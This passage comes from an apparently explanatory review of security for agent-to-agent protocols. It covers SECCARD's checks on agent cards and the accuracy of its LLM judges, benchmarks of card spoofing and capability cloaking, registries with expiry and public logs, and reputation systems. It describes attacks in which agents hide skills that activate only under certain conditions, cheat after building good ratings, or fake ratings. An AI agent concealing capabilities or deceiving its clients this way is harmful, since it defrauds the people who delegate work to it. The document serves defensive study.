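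The researchers' threat model also includes an attack they did not observe, in which someone takes over a legitimate provider and replaces its card. They consider this worse than a new malicious provider because the attacker inherits any allowlist entry or manual review the victim has earned.

SECCARD checks an agent card before an orchestrator uses it. It first confirms that the required fields are present. It then applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. Finally, a separate language model with no tools or memory classifies the text as benign, suspicious or malicious.

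To test the language-model judges, the researchers added ten kinds of attack to each of 60 benign real cards, which gave 600 altered cards. They also had a model write 260 harmful cards from scratch. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Untrusted real cards flagged (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Added attacks caught (of 600) | Invented cards caught (of 260) |
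|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

In the test with added attacks, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards (1.7%). With so few cards, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The first two columns are a better guide to ordinary use. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 untrusted ones and 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. A company that chose a judge for its price could end up with one that misses most attacks.

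SECCARD evaluates a card as it is at the time of the check. The office could run it again whenever the card changes, at about four seconds per card with GPT-5.5, but the judge still wouldn't see the old card. If an intruder changed only Harrow's service address, to an ordinary-looking one on another domain, the new card might look harmless, but comparing it with the approved card would reveal the change. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who change their cards over time to future work, along with checks on whether an agent behaves as its card describes.

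### What the attack benchmarks measure

*A2ASecBench* tests six attacks on the A2A Project's official demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance, and several succeeded every time. Developers write demonstrations to show how a protocol works, so this result is weak evidence of how the attacks would fare against a company that has added its own defences.

Two of the attacks concern an agent's card. In card spoofing, an orchestrator must pick the genuine card from a set that includes ten altered copies. An orchestrator that guessed would be wrong 10 times in 11, so the test mainly shows whether it has any reliable way to tell cards apart. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) studied a related attack in a test system. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, manipulated cards redirected orchestrators to addresses the attacker controlled, and the study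 also compared ways to detect such cards.

Capability cloaking is closer to trust drift. The card lists only harmless skills, but the agent has others:

`hidden skills = actual skills − skills on the card`

The hidden skills may become active only under certain conditions, as with the server that behaves well for N calls. Li and colleagues measure the damage as the drop in the whole system's performance on ordinary tasks. This measure would miss an agent that secretly copied every invoice while doing its job properly.

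*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that follows protocol attacks through long tasks shared among several agents. It classes the tasks in *A2ASecBench* as having a bounded number of steps. Longer tasks model the Harrow case better, because a wrong amount in June could affect reminders, accounts and tax returns months later.

Neither the card survey nor the capability cloaking study shows how often operators edit their agent cards, or how often an agent changes while its card stays the same. The survey did not follow its 310 cards over time, and the cloaked agents had their hidden skills from the start. Bharti's rates for MCP registry records can't be used to estimate either frequency, because those records describe different things from agent cards. Fetching the 310 cards again every week would measure edits with little effort. Measuring changes behind unchanged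 cards would require enough repeated test jobs to separate real change from a model's normal variation.

### Registries with expiry dates and public logs

A registry could at least make old approvals expire. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system modelled on the internet's domain name system. A central root keeps a list of authorized registries. Each registry checks that an applicant controls its domain or other identifier, then publishes a card showing the agent's online status and when its registration expires. Clients search through a resolver, which copies the registries' data and leaves out expired, revoked or untrusted agents.

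If Harrow went out of business and let its registration lapse, a new client would no longer find it. A client that had already stored Harrow's address would have to query the resolver again to detect the lapse. In tests of a prototype, a lookup took 25 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a client to do one before every job. The resolver copies its data periodically, so it could still return an agent for a short time after the agent was revoked.

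The design also includes a public log of registrations and certificates. If an intruder obtained a new certificate in Harrow's name, Harrow or its customers could notice the entry in the log. The log wouldn't reveal a new model, and a buyer who took over Harrow's domain and keys might not need a new entry. Zhang and colleagues report the prototype's speed, which doesn't show how well the system resists an attack.

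Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor sign a statement for each skill, linking it to an agent, the agent's key and a period of validity. Clients would require a valid statement before delegating sensitive work. An assessor might examine Harrow's billing skill in January and certify it until December. The statement would be better evidence than Harrow's own description, but Lotfi and colleagues say it would not show how the agent behaves in use. It would still be valid in June, when the invoices would be €450 too high.

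### Reputation records and late defection

Another approach is to publish what earlier customers experienced. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines shared registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and the results of independent checks. The blockchain makes it hard for Harrow to delete a bad rating, but it doesn't ensure that ratings are accurate.

Like a host's own trust score, such a record is weakest against late defection, in which an agent cheats after a long run of good ratings. Suppose clients accept any agent with at least 90% good ratings, and Harrow has 200 good ones. It stays above the limit until it has 23 bad ratings:

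`200 / (200 + 22) = 90.1%`

`200 / (200 + 23) = 89.7%`

If only one in four cheated customers notices and leaves a rating, Harrow could cheat about 92 customers before new clients began to reject it. Late ratings can raise that number, because a customer may take weeks to discover that a payment went to the wrong account.

If only the latest 30 ratings counted, the fourth bad one would trigger the limit, after about 16 cheated customers. But Harrow could then clear its record with 30 good ratings, which it might write itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, lists the ability to open accounts without identification as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrencies. This would also let a dishonest operator invent satisfied customers or return under a new name. A reputation system can make this more expensive by accepting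 ratings only from clients who paid for a job, but an operator who pays itself gets most of the money back.

The survey also covers a more direct way to deal with hidden code. Special hardware or a cryptographic proof can certify that a particular output came from a particular program and input. If Harrow ran its agent this way and treated the model and instructions as part of the program, the certificate for the June invoice would show a different program from the one used in March. Harrow would have to agree to this, and someone would have to review each new program. The certificate also wouldn't cover Pell's agent, which runs on another company's machines.
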